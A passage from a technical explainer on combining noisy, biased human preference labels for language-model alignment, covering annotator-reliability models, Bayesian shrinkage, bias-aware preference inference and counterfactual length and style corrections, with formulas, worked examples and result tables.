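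If several annotators judged quality, they would agree with one another too, and the votes would show two camps that a single hidden label can't explain. A developer could look for such unexplained agreement, but couldn't tell from it which camp was right. A minority who consistently want something different from the rest can also receive low weights without having made any mistakes.

### Adding difficulty

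Hard pairs also break independence, because they make every annotator more likely to err at the same time. In 2009, Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, added difficulty to the model and called the result GLAD, for Generative model of Labels, Abilities, and Difficulties. They worked with labelled images, but the formula applies equally to pairs of answers:

log-odds(annotator i labels item j correctly) = α_i × β_j

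Here α is the annotator's ability and β is how easy the item is. An annotator with an α of 2 is right 95% of the time when β is 1.5 and 60% of the time when β is 0.2. When β is close to zero, even the best annotators are guessing. A negative α means the annotator reliably gives the wrong label, so the model counts their votes in reverse.

Whitehill and colleagues simulated 50 labellers and 1,000 images, half of them hard. All the labellers were right on the easy images. On the hard ones, good labellers were right 95% of the time and poor ones 54%. GLAD mislabelled 4.5% of the images, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and majority voting 11.2%. The paper gives the ratio of good to poor labellers as 25 to 1, but at that ratio the poor labellers would almost never outvote the good ones, so the ratio is presumably reversed.

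The Dawid–Skene model did worse because it averages each labeller's accuracy over easy and hard images. Its estimates would be about 0.98 for good labellers and 0.77 for poor ones, which give a good labeller's vote about three times the weight of a poor one's. On the hard images, where the weights matter, a good labeller's vote should have about 18 times the weight.

GLAD also did better than majority voting on real data. Twenty online workers judged whether each of 160 photographed smiles involved the muscle around the eyes, a sign of enjoyment. GLAD's labels matched those of two certified experts on 78% of the photographs, compared with 72% for majority voting. A muscle either contracts or doesn't, so it was reasonable to assume a single true label for this task.

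*Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) extends the idea by also letting items differ in how well they separate good annotators from poor ones and in how easy they are to guess. Difficulty explains why annotators err on the same items, but not why they err in the same direction. In the length example, GLAD could also fit the votes perfectly by treating "the longer answer" as the hidden label and every pair as equally easy.

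### Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, combine the Dawid–Skene model with DPO in a method called Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They assume that each comparison has "a latent true preference" that reflects the difference in quality between the answers. They say this assumption serves to combine conflicting votes into a coherent signal and isn't meant to force a single objectively correct answer. In their equations, however, any vote that differs from the hidden label still counts as an error in the annotator's matrix.

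Votes and hidden labels in RGPO can be A, B or tie, where A means that the first answer is better. After running EM, the method gives each pair its most probable label and drops the pairs labelled as ties. Each annotator receives a reliability score q, the average of the three entries in her matrix where the vote matches the true label:

q = (C(A, A) + C(B, B) + C(tie, tie)) / 3

This score mixes accuracy with willingness to call a tie. An annotator who finds the better answer 95% of the time but never votes for a tie scores 0.63, lower than the 0.75 scored by one who is right 75% of the time on all three labels.

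RGPO then weights each remaining pair by how far its annotators agree. It sets tie votes aside and divides the rest into shares proportional to q. If P is the total share voting for A, the weight is

s = 1 + P log₂ P + (1 − P) log₂(1 − P)

weight = ½ (tanh(s/λ) + 1)

where λ is a constant, 1 by default, and tanh is a function that rises smoothly from 0 toward 1 as its input grows from 0. The quantity s is 1 for a unanimous vote and 0 for an even split. Training multiplies the pair's DPO loss by the weight.

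This formula gives an evenly split pair a weight of 0.50 and a unanimous pair 0.88, so an evenly split pair keeps more than half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues describe the weights of contested pairs as minimal, which would require further rescaling. The weights can also conflict with the inferred labels. In the earlier example, annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 voted A, B and B, and the Dawid–Skene calculation gave A a probability of 0.80. If the accuracies are used as reliability scores, A's share of the vote is 0.9/2.1, or 43%, and the pair's weight is 0.51. The method would therefore label the pair A with fair confidence but give it almost the same weight as an evenly split pair.

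### Training on the corrected labels

MultiPref, one of the two datasets Huang and colleagues used, has 10,461 pairs of answers to 5,323 prompts. Two experts with graduate degrees in the relevant subject and two ordinary crowdworkers compared each pair, with 227 annotators in total (*ResponseRank*, 2025). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) examined the 2,885 pairs on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. In such cases, the Dawid–Skene label depends on the four annotators' estimated matrices, with no separate weight for a graduate degree.

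The other dataset was a version of HelpSteer2 with 11,824 pairs, for which annotators had rated each answer separately. Both datasets include judgments of several qualities, but Huang and colleagues used only those of helpfulness.

They trained two models of seven to eight billion parameters, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, with DPO and two of its variants. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and SimPO drops the reference policy and adjusts for length. The table gives win rates in percent on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard. In AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge compares answers with GPT-4's, and the score is adjusted for length. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult queries. In each cell, the first figure is for the comparison run, which used unweighted voting, and the second is for RGPO.

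| Data and method | Llama-3, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3, Arena-Hard | Qwen2.5, AlpacaEval 2 | Qwen2.5, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, DPO | 35.6 → 38.3 | 43.7 → 46.6 | 50.8 → 52.0 | 78.2 → 77.1 |
| MultiPref, SimPO | 60.5 → 63.3 | 36.1 → 37.6 | 73.1 → 80.1 | 82.8 → 85.2 |
| MultiPref, IPO | 42.0 → 42.9 | 51.9 → 53.1 | 54.6 → 55.8 | 81.3 → 80.9 |
| HelpSteer2, DPO | 28.8 → 31.8 | 35.0 → 36.7 | 44.3 → 46.4 | 74.8 → 76.9 |
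| HelpSteer2, SimPO | 28.6 → 40.3 | 6.1 → 26.1 | 31.0 → 38.5 | 56.7 → 64.9 |
| HelpSteer2, IPO | 38.7 → 38.8 | 40.0 → 41.8 | 47.6 → 48.2 | 76.4 → 78.5 |
| No preference training | 30.3 | 36.9 | 49.1 | 74.4 |

RGPO scored higher in 32 of the 36 comparisons, counting AlpacaEval's unadjusted win rates. The four declines were small and all occurred with Qwen2.5. Fifteen gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. The largest gains on HelpSteer2 only partly reversed the damage from training that had gone badly wrong. With Qwen2.5 on that dataset, both AlpacaEval scores were below the untrained model's for every method, even with RGPO.

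Most of the benefit seems to come from the inferred labels. When Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3 on MultiPref, its adjusted AlpacaEval score was 35.6 with plain DPO, 35.8 with the weights alone, 37.5 with the inferred labels alone, and 38.3 with the full method.

Ties are far more common among the inferred labels than under unweighted voting, rising from 12% to 29% of pairs on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. The paper codes its labels inconsistently, defining +1 as a vote for the second answer and later using it for the first, but this doesn't affect the share of ties. In its counts for MultiPref, the first answer is preferred about twice as often as the second, whereas Jha found that the second is preferred 1.78 times as often as the first in the labels.

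Huang and colleagues interpret the extra ties as ambiguous pairs for which voting had forced a choice. A split vote may mean that the answers are about equally good, but it may also mean that the annotators disagree about what makes an answer good. The hidden label "tie" covers both cases.

Dropping so many pairs might explain part of the improvement. To test this, Huang and colleagues removed votes that annotators had marked as guesses or as not confident, and got smaller gains. But that filter removed only 4% of the votes, while RGPO left about 19% fewer pairs to train on than unweighted voting did. A fairer comparison would drop the same number of pairs by a simple rule, such as removing those with the closest votes. The smaller training set also explains why training took about 19% less time.

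### Missing identities and missing difficulty

A more basic problem with the HelpSteer2 results is that the data don't record who gave each rating. Huang and colleagues instead treated each of the six positions in the record as one annotator, so all the ratings listed first count as one person's work. According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), about 1,000 crowdworkers supplied the ratings. Each confusion matrix therefore describes a mixture of people, and a careful annotator's votes count the same as a careless one's if they share a position.

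Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the positions don't identify people, but argue that they capture real differences. Estimated reliability ranged from 0.48 to 0.70 across positions, and average scores and the score gap between the two answers also varied. But the tasks could have caused these differences. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) counted only 2,467 HelpSteer2 items with four or more ratings, so the later positions cover a small part of the data. If the vendor called in extra annotators mainly for contested tasks, those positions would have unusual error rates regardless of who filled them.

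RGPO's gains on HelpSteer2 don't prove that it captures differences between annotators either, since weighting by agreement and dropping ties could help without any information about individuals. Shuffling the positions at random within each item and refitting the model would test this. If the gains remained, they could not have come from differences between annotators.

MultiPref does identify its annotators, who supplied an average of about 184 votes each. Most of their reliability scores lie between 0.5 and 0.8, and the mean is 0.65. Huang and colleagues found that the scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to people who had labelled very few pairs, so those scores probably reflect too little data more than poor judgment.

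Huang and colleagues also say that their reliability scores account for the difficulty of the comparisons, so that someone who labels many ambiguous pairs isn't unfairly penalized, because EM estimates the matrices jointly with the true labels. But the likelihood contains no term for difficulty, and joint estimation doesn't add one. Suppose there are no ties and an annotator is right on 90% of clear pairs. If half her pairs are so ambiguous that A and B end up equally probable, each of those counts as half right, and her estimated accuracy falls to 0.70. An equally skilled colleague who labelled only clear pairs would get 0.90. A difficulty term like GLAD's β could distinguish low skill from difficult pairs.

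### When each pair has one label

Many preference datasets have only one vote per pair, so an annotator has no colleagues to agree or disagree with. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the policy under training in place of the missing colleagues. Like Huang and colleagues, they assume a hidden correct preference, but each annotator has a single reliability, η. If the policy implies a probability p that the recorded winner is the better answer, the probability that the label is correct is

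w = pη / (pη + (1 − p)(1 − η))

For an annotator with an η of 0.7, a label to which the policy assigns a probability of 0.8 gets a w of 0.90. If the probability is only 0.2, w is 0.37, and training then pushes the policy more toward the rejected answer than the chosen one. Each update sets η to the average of w over the annotator's labels.

On MultiPref, this raised Llama-3's adjusted AlpacaEval score from 36.7 with plain DPO to 41.1. Mistral 7B improved from 28.5 to 35.5 on a dataset without annotator identities, where Cao and colleagues treated all the labels as coming from one annotator. That gain probably came from discounting labels that were unlikely under the policy, since the method couldn't tell annotators apart on this dataset. The size of the gain also depended on the initial value of η, and starting at 0.75 or 0.99 instead of 0.9 lowered the score to about 31.

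Cao and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true reliabilities if the policy's probabilities already match the true preferences. When they corrupted labels at random, the estimates closely tracked the actual error rates. A shared bias violates the condition in their proof. A policy that has learned to favour long answers assigns a high probability to labels that favour length, which raises the estimated reliability of the annotators who gave them and lowers the estimate for annotators who chose a shorter, better answer.

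## Bayesian corrections for differences between annotators

An annotator who gets three of her first four labels wrong may be careless or may have been unlucky with hard pairs. Maximum likelihood, which is used to fit the Dawid–Skene model, estimates her accuracy at 0.25, so her next vote counts as evidence for the answer she rejected. Short records are common in crowdsourced projects, where annotators often supply only 20 to 50 labels each.

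Bayesian methods start with a prior, a probability distribution over the accuracies that seem plausible before anyone looks at her labels. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of her labels, and rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, gives the posterior, which describes what is plausible afterwards. The usual prior for an accuracy is a Beta distribution, which works like a stock of imaginary labels. A Beta(8, 2) prior is equivalent to eight correct labels and two wrong ones. If the developer could check her labels, the posterior mean would be

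(8 + number correct) / (10 + number checked)

An annotator with one correct label out of four gets an estimated accuracy of 0.64, while one with 100 out of 400 gets 0.26. The prior keeps a few mistakes from sharply lowering a new annotator's estimate, but it hardly affects the estimate for someone with a long record.

### Ranking items with unreliable annotators

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, added annotator quality to the Bradley–Terry model and called the result Crowd-BT. Each annotator has a probability η of voting with the true ranking:

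P(she picks A over B) = η × σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − η) × σ(s(B) − s(A))

Here s is an item's score. When η is 1, this is the ordinary Bradley–Terry model. When η is 0.5, the annotator picks each item half the time whatever their scores, so her votes have no effect on the ranking. When η is near 0, she usually reverses the order, and the model treats her vote for one item as a vote for the other. If A scores 1 above B, an annotator with an η of 0.9 picks A 68% of the time and one with an η of 0.1 picks it 32% of the time.

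Each item keeps the same score in all its comparisons, so Crowd-BT can assess an annotator even on pairs that nobody else labelled. This works for items that recur, such as documents or competing chatbots. In most preference datasets an answer appears in only one pair, so a reward model or policy would have to supply the scores, as the policy does in Cao and colleagues' method.

Chen and colleagues simulated 100 annotators who cast 4,000 votes on pairs drawn from 100 items. The table shows the share of all pairs that each method ordered correctly. Fitting Crowd-BT requires starting values for η, and the researchers either set them all to 1 or tested each annotator on five pairs with known answers.

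| Average η | Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting at 1 | Crowd-BT, starting from five known pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.90 |
| 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.88 |

When most annotators voted the wrong way, Crowd-BT without the known pairs produced a nearly reversed ranking, slightly worse than the Bradley–Terry model's. The reversed solution fits the votes as well as the correct one, as with the Dawid–Skene model, but five known pairs per annotator were enough for Crowd-BT to reach the correct solution.

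The gain on real data was smaller. In 12,728 comparisons, 624 crowdworkers judged which of two documents was harder to read. Crowd-BT put 69.8% of pairs in the right order, compared with 68.2% for the Bradley–Terry model. Crowd-BT also estimated that about half the crowdworkers were perfect, which is hard to believe on such a subtle task. They averaged only 20 labels each, and this version of the method has no prior on η to pull it away from 1.

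A second version has a Beta prior on η and normal priors on the scores, and updates them after every vote. It was slightly less accurate, at 68.2%, but its posteriors show which estimates are uncertain. Chen and colleagues used them to choose the next pair to label and the annotator to label it, and reached 90% of the best accuracy at 3% of the labelling cost.

### BBQ and the influence of its priors

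Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons*, use priors throughout. Their model, BBQ, assumes that an annotator makes a real judgment with probability q and otherwise flips a coin:

P(she picks A over B) = q × σ(s(A) − s(B)) + (1 − q) / 2

This is Crowd-BT with q equal to 2η − 1, except that q cannot fall below zero. BBQ can therefore ignore an annotator who reliably votes the wrong way, but it cannot learn from her by reversing her votes.

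The fitting procedure is expectation–maximization. For each vote, the expectation step computes the probability g that the annotator made a real judgment, where p is the probability that the current scores give to her choice:

g = qp / (qp + (1 − q)/2)

The maximization step then updates her quality. With a Beta(α, β) prior and n votes,

new q = (sum of g over her votes + α − 1) / (n + α + β − 2)

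It also updates the items. Writing λ for e^s, and a and b for the two constants of a Gamma prior on λ,

new λ(A) = (sum of g over A's wins + a − 1) / (sum of g / (λ(A) + λ(opponent)) over A's comparisons + b)

Without the prior on λ, an item that won every comparison would get an infinite score.

Aczel and colleagues set the prior's α to 10 and β to 2, which makes 0.9 the most probable quality for a new annotator. Suppose an annotator always votes against answers that the scores give an 80% chance of being preferred. If the scores stay fixed, repeated updates lower the annotator's quality, q, to 0.83 after four such votes and to 0.29 after forty. Without the prior, four votes would lower it to 0.

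To test BBQ, Aczel and colleagues repeatedly resampled the annotators in a dataset and checked how often each method ranked the best item first. The methods differed most clearly in a study where people judged which of two compressed images looked more like the original. With 62 unscreened annotators, BBQ ranked the best compression method first in 61% of resamples, compared with 32% for Crowd-BT and 24% for a Bayesian Bradley–Terry model that does not account for annotator quality. With 50 annotators who had passed vision tests, all three did so in at least 97% of resamples. Agreement with the full reference ranking hardly differed between the three in either group.

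The choice of priors may explain much of BBQ's advantage. On the combined image data, the Bayesian Bradley–Terry model found the best item in 77% of resamples and BBQ in 99%. But when Aczel and colleagues gave the Bradley–Terry model a stronger prior on the scores, it reached 99.5%, though the rest of its ranking became slightly less accurate. BBQ fell to 80% with a Beta(200, 2) prior, which treats nearly every annotator as excellent until they have cast hundreds of votes.

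A low q means only that an annotator's votes fit the consensus scores poorly. Like the Dawid–Skene model, BBQ can therefore reduce the influence of people who simply have different tastes.

### Shrinkage

Priors are also useful when annotators give ratings. Some people rarely rate anything above 60 on a 100-point scale, while others rarely rate anything below it. If an annotator's first few ratings are high, the developer has to decide how much of that to attribute to a lasting habit.

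Consider an annotator whose ratings average 12 points above the group's ratings of the same answers. Lasting offsets vary between annotators with a variance τ² of 100, and one annotator's ratings scatter around her own level with a variance σ² of 400. The average of n ratings then has an error variance of σ²/n. If the developer multiplies the observed offset by a weight w, the expected squared error is

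w² × σ²/n + (1 − w)² × τ²

The first term comes from luck in her ratings, and the second is the cost of pulling unusual annotators toward the average. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best weight:

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

With four ratings, σ²/n is 100, w is 0.5 and the corrected offset is 6. With forty ratings, σ²/n is 10, w is 0.91 and the corrected offset is 10.9.

| Number of ratings | Weight | Corrected offset | Remaining uncertainty (standard deviation) |
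|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 7.1 |
| 40 | 0.91 | 10.9 | 3.0 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 11.9 | 1.0 |

Statisticians call this shrinkage. If offsets and errors follow normal distributions, the corrected offset is also the posterior mean under a prior centred on the group average. With four ratings, its expected squared error is 50, half that of either accepting the 12 points in full or ignoring them.

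The developer can estimate τ² from the ratings. If everyone has given four ratings, the observed offsets should have a variance of τ² + 100, so an observed variance of 200 implies that τ² is 100. Estimating the prior from the data in this way is called empirical Bayes. It lowers the average error across annotators, but can raise the error for those who really are unusual. With four ratings, an annotator whose lasting offset is 30 will get an estimate of about 15 on average.

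### Fitting each annotator's scale

Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applies shrinkage to the output of a reward model. Each annotator gets her own straight line for converting reward scores into ratings:

rating = slope × reward score + offset + error

PEBS fits a line to each annotator's ratings. The slope describes how widely her ratings are spread, and the offset describes how high they are overall. PEBS then shrinks her slope and offset separately toward the population's values. It leaves the reward model unchanged.

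Raj tested the method on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. The test covered 1,394 participants with at least six ratings each and measured the typical error in predicting ratings not used in fitting.

| Method | Typical error in points | Change from one shared line |
|---|---|---|
| One line for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| A separate line for each annotator | 23.73 | −7.02% |
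| Separate lines with shrinkage (PEBS) | 23.33 | −8.58% |

On PRISM, the estimated variance was about 116 between annotators' offsets and 552 within one annotator's ratings. The estimated offset for an annotator with six ratings is therefore 56% of her observed offset.

Most of the improvement comes from learning which annotators give high ratings and which give low ones, since shrinking the offsets alone reduced the error by 7.46%. The reduction fell to 5.88% when Raj predicted ratings in conversations that the fit had not used. Shrinkage mattered most for annotators with little data. PEBS did worse than the shared line with only three ratings from each annotator but beat it once it had five, whereas separate lines without shrinkage needed 20 to break even. Overall, PEBS helped 72% of annotators and hurt 28%.

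Demographic information was a poor substitute for an annotator's own ratings. Of six characteristics, including age, region and political orientation, only gender had a detectable effect on the offsets, and it explained less than 2% of their variation.

PEBS also reduced the error on a set of harm ratings by 9.66%, but the evidence that it helps with preference labels is much weaker. A line with a positive slope keeps answers in the same order, so PEBS cannot change which of two answers it predicts an annotator will prefer. Accuracy on PRISM pairs was 68.3% with or without the correction. PEBS can change the predicted strength of a preference, which matters for training. It reduced the average Bradley–Terry loss by 5.7%, although the loss on the median pair hardly changed. On MultiPref, where annotators compare answers on a five-point scale, Raj's formula predicted an 18% reduction in error,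 but the actual reduction was 0.5%. Raj attributes this to the formula's assumption of normally distributed ratings.

Because PEBS predicts each annotator's own ratings, it doesn't need a single true rating. In the earlier example, adding 6 points to the group average predicts the annotator's next rating. Subtracting 6 points from her rating estimates what an average annotator would have given. This estimate is a corrected label only if the group average is correct. If every annotator overrates confident answers by ten points, the group average includes those ten points, and shrinkage doesn't remove them.

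### Inferring preferences and biases together

Removing a bias that everyone shares requires a model of the bias itself. Researchers have studied this mainly in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what people want from what they do. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, treat a person's preferences, beliefs and biases as unknowns and estimate them together:

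P(preferences, beliefs, biases | choices) ∝ P(choices | preferences, beliefs, biases) × P(preferences, beliefs, biases)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The first factor on the right comes from a model of how a person with given preferences, beliefs and biases would choose, and the second is the prior.

One of their biases is hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k is the strength of the bias. Suppose a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 to Alice, a donut is worth 6, and k is 1. When she sets out, the donut shop is three steps away and the café is five. The donut is then worth 6/4 = 1.5 and the café meal 10/6 ≈ 1.7, so she heads for the café. When she reaches the door of the donut shop, the donut is worth 6 and the café meal, still two steps away, is worth 10/3 ≈ 3.3, so she goes in.

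A model that allows only random errors would have to treat her change of course as noise. Evans and colleagues' model can explain it as temptation if she values the café more than the donut, but not by enough to resist the donut. False beliefs can also explain a choice. For example, someone may walk toward a noodle shop without knowing it has closed.

In another example, the person goes to the donut shop twice and the café once, taking a long detour to the café to avoid passing the donut shop. The model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the café, while a model without discounting infers a preference for donuts. Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% of them judged that the person preferred the café. Both figures are only slightly above one half. The comparison shows that the model's inferences somewhat resemble people's, but not that either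 are correct about what the person wants. The model also treats the undiscounted value of each meal as the true preference. Someone who thinks the enjoyment of the moment should count would define the true preference differently.

### When the assumed bias is wrong

In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan, Critch and Dragan used simulated people to measure how much the choice of bias model affects the rewards inferred. They gave the simulated people biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control, then inferred their rewards with either the correct model or one that assumed only random error. Simulation let them compare each inferred reward with the true one, which nobody can observe in real people.

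If the model of a person's bias was correct, biased behaviour could reveal more about their preferences than rational behaviour. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned far ahead merged into the same gap however much she cared about speed, so her behaviour revealed almost nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver overtook only if she cared a lot about speed. Chan and colleagues tested several types of bias in small random problems, and nearly every type was, at some strength, more informative than perfect rationality.

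Inference with the wrong model was often worse than using no data at all. The random problems had 64 possible rewards, so a uniform prior gives the true one a probability of 1.6%, and inference with the wrong model could push it below that. For example, a short-sighted person may take a small reward nearby because she hasn't noticed a larger one further off, and a model that assumes random error will infer that she values the two about equally. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength usually still gave better results than assuming only random error.

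More data cannot correct this kind of mistake, because a posterior measures uncertainty only within the assumed model. In the earlier length example, the short answer was better by 0.3 in log-odds, but a length bias of 0.5 gave the long answer 55% of the votes. With 10,000 votes, a flat prior and a model with no term for length bias, the 95% credible interval for the long answer's advantage is 0.16 to 0.24, which excludes the true value of −0.3.

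Adding an unknown length bias to the model makes the uncertainty more honest, but the votes determine only the sum of the quality gap and the bias, so the prior on the bias has to separate them:

| Prior on the length bias | Estimated lead of the long answer |
|---|---|
| 0, give or take 0.1 | 0.2, give or take 0.1 |
| 0, give or take 0.5 | 0.2, give or take 0.5 |
| 0.5, give or take 0.1 | −0.3, give or take 0.1 |

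These results barely change if the developer collects more votes. The first and third are equally precise, but only the third is correct, because its prior was correct. Proofs that bias cannot be inferred from behaviour alone show that this problem applies well beyond a single pair.

Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how a model can assign increasing probability to a false conclusion. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. After six days, a model that allows for random error but not procrastination gives a very high probability that she doesn't care about the task. When she does it, that probability returns to about where it started, because the model now treats all her behaviour as noise. A model that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care.

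How much damage a slightly wrong model does depends on where it is wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny error can lead to an enormous mistake about the reward, but their construction places the error on exactly the actions that appear in the data. They also prove a more hopeful result for models in which raising a reward never makes a person return to an option she had begun to avoid. In its precise form, this condition is strong log-concavity, and it gives

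expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence between actual and assumed behaviour

where c measures how sharply the log-probability of a choice curves as the reward changes. Improving the model of human behaviour therefore tightens the limit on the error. But the limit can still be too loose for comparing two similar answers. In the length example, the divergence is only 0.03, and the ranking is nevertheless reversed.

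People's biases may also change as they gain experience. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, study how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to choose well. They prove guarantees for some methods and show that no guarantee is possible in other cases.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, bring a simpler version of these ideas to language models. They assume that annotators have true preferences which cognitive biases can obscure. An AI judge estimates the probability D that a label reflects such a bias, and training multiplies the score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula by

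w = σ(k × (θ − D))

where θ is the threshold at which w equals one half and k sets how sharply w falls around it. With θ at 0.5 and k at 10, a label with a D of 0.8 gets a w of 0.05, and one with a D of 0.2 gets 0.95. When two answers have equal scores, a label's pull on them is proportional to w, so one label that looks sound outweighs three that look biased.

Horter and colleagues tested this on questions designed to trigger biases such as the gambler's fallacy, with simulated labels that favoured the biased answer three to one. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it. The method handles a suspect label as noisy by giving it a small w, so it doesn't require an estimate of how strong the bias is, but it does require a judge that can recognise bias. If the judge gives every label a low D, the biased majority still determines the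 outcome.

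## Counterfactual corrections for length, style and other attributes

A bias that every annotator shares leaves no trace in their disagreements, and a prior on the bias helps only if it is accurate. Another approach starts from the answers instead of the annotators. To find the counterfactual label, the developer picks an attribute, such as length, and asks which answer would have won if the two had matched on it. (How the same annotator would choose if she were free of bias is a different counterfactual, because it changes her and leaves the answers as they are.)

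Developers can correct for an attribute such as length in a win rate, in the training pairs, or in the scores of a finished reward model. In each case they have to decide how much of a preference is due to the attribute, and the data alone rarely determine that.

### Removing length from a win rate

Suppose a model's answers win 60% of comparisons with a baseline's but are also longer. A 60% win rate is 0.41 in log-odds. If a regression attributes 0.50 to the extra length, −0.09 is left, which gives an estimated win rate of 48% at equal length.

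Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, introduced this correction for AlpacaEval, whose AI judge compares each model with a baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, on 805 instructions. Their regression is

log-odds(model beats baseline) = (θ_model − θ_baseline) + φ × tanh(d/s) + (ψ_model − ψ_baseline) × γ

Here θ is a model's general strength, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the weight on length. The last term accounts for instructions that are unusually hard or easy for the baseline. The tanh function reduces the effect of each further increase in length. With φ at 0.66, an answer that is one standard deviation longer gains 0.50, while an answer that is three standard deviations longer gains only 0.66. To get the adjusted win rate, the researchers set d to zero, compute the model's chance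 of winning on each instruction, and average the results.

They tested the adjustment by telling models to be as concise as possible or as detailed as possible. The table shows win rates in percent before and after the adjustment.

| Type of answer | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Concise | 22.9 → 41.9 | 9.2 → 18.2 |
| Ordinary | 50.0 → 50.0 | 15.7 → 25.3 |
| Detailed | 64.3 → 51.6 | 24.4 → 30.3 |

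The adjustment removes most of the advantage that GPT-4 Turbo gained by writing more. Its concise answers still lose to its ordinary ones, and the regression can't show whether this is because some length bias remains or because the concise answers left out something useful.

The adjusted ranking also agreed better with the ranking from Chatbot Arena, which is based on human votes. The correlation across 38 models rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI judge had probably favoured long answers more than the Arena's voters did. The voters may have favoured them too, since their votes were not adjusted for length.

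A developer could also exploit the correction by shortening a model's answers only on the instructions where it does badly. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and raise the model's score to compensate. Dubois and colleagues guard against this with a mild penalty on large values of φ, so that the regression attributes poor results first to the model and only then to length.

This works well for a leaderboard, where each model has hundreds of comparisons with the same baseline. It doesn't directly give a corrected label for a single pair of answers, which is what a reward model needs.

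### Training on rewritten answers

One way to get such labels is to rewrite the answers so that they match on the attribute. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, started with 699,000 labelled pairs and sampled 50,000 of those in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. They then had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the answers. Some rewrites changed the length but kept the content, for instance by cutting filler, while others kept the length and removed details or substituted wrong information.

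Suppose a reward model prefers a long answer A to a short answer B. Let A′ be a rewrite with A's content and B's length. If the reward model prefers B to A′, Kim and colleagues conclude that it originally preferred A because of its length. They flagged the 47% of pairs in which more than half of the rewrites flipped the preference this way. The rate in the full dataset may be quite different, because they sampled only pairs in which the longer answer won. A reward model with unstable scores would also flip often, so rewriting answers without changing their length would be a useful control.

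For each flip, they added a training pair that labels B as better than A′. They also added pairs that label an original answer as better than a version of the same length with worse content. The label for B and A′ comes from a reward model, not a human comparison. This relies on the assumption that any preference between answers of equal length is about their content. If the reward model judges content poorly, the next reward model will be trained on its mistakes.

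The researchers retrained a small reward model on 412,286 of these pairs. On Arena comparisons in which people had preferred a much shorter answer, its accuracy rose from 25% to 49%. Chance accuracy is 50%, so the retraining removed a strong bias toward long answers but did not enable the model to identify good short ones. Its score on RewardBench also stayed near chance, at 49% before and 51% after.

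The policy trained against this reward model nevertheless did considerably better than one trained against the uncorrected reward model. Its length-adjusted win rate against Llama 2 was 37.2%, up from 19.0%, and its answers were 45% shorter. The unadjusted win rate also rose, from 28.5% to 32.6%. This smaller gain is more persuasive because the unadjusted measure gives no credit for shorter answers.

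In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) first checked what people think of length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness in answers. For each attribute, they made 100 pairs of answers that differed mainly in that attribute and asked three people to judge each pair. The preferences of four reward models differed from the majority human judgment on 39.4% of pairs on average. Overall, people mildly disliked the attributes, but the reward models scored answers with them higher.

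To retrain the reward models, the researchers took pairs in which neither answer showed the attribute, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, and kept the original label. This is safer than reversing a label, since a rejected answer would presumably still lose with jargon added. But that assumption fails when the attribute improves the answer, as a list sometimes does.

Average disagreement with the human majority fell to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. The original reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and sycophantic answers less often. They had no excess preference to correct, and the new training pairs could only lower the scores. The increases amount to four or five of the 100 pairs per attribute for each reward model, so they may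 be partly due to chance.

The result for sycophancy is a failure if corrected labels should match what people prefer, because the reward models moved further from those preferences. A developer who thinks flattery should never count would consider the result an improvement.

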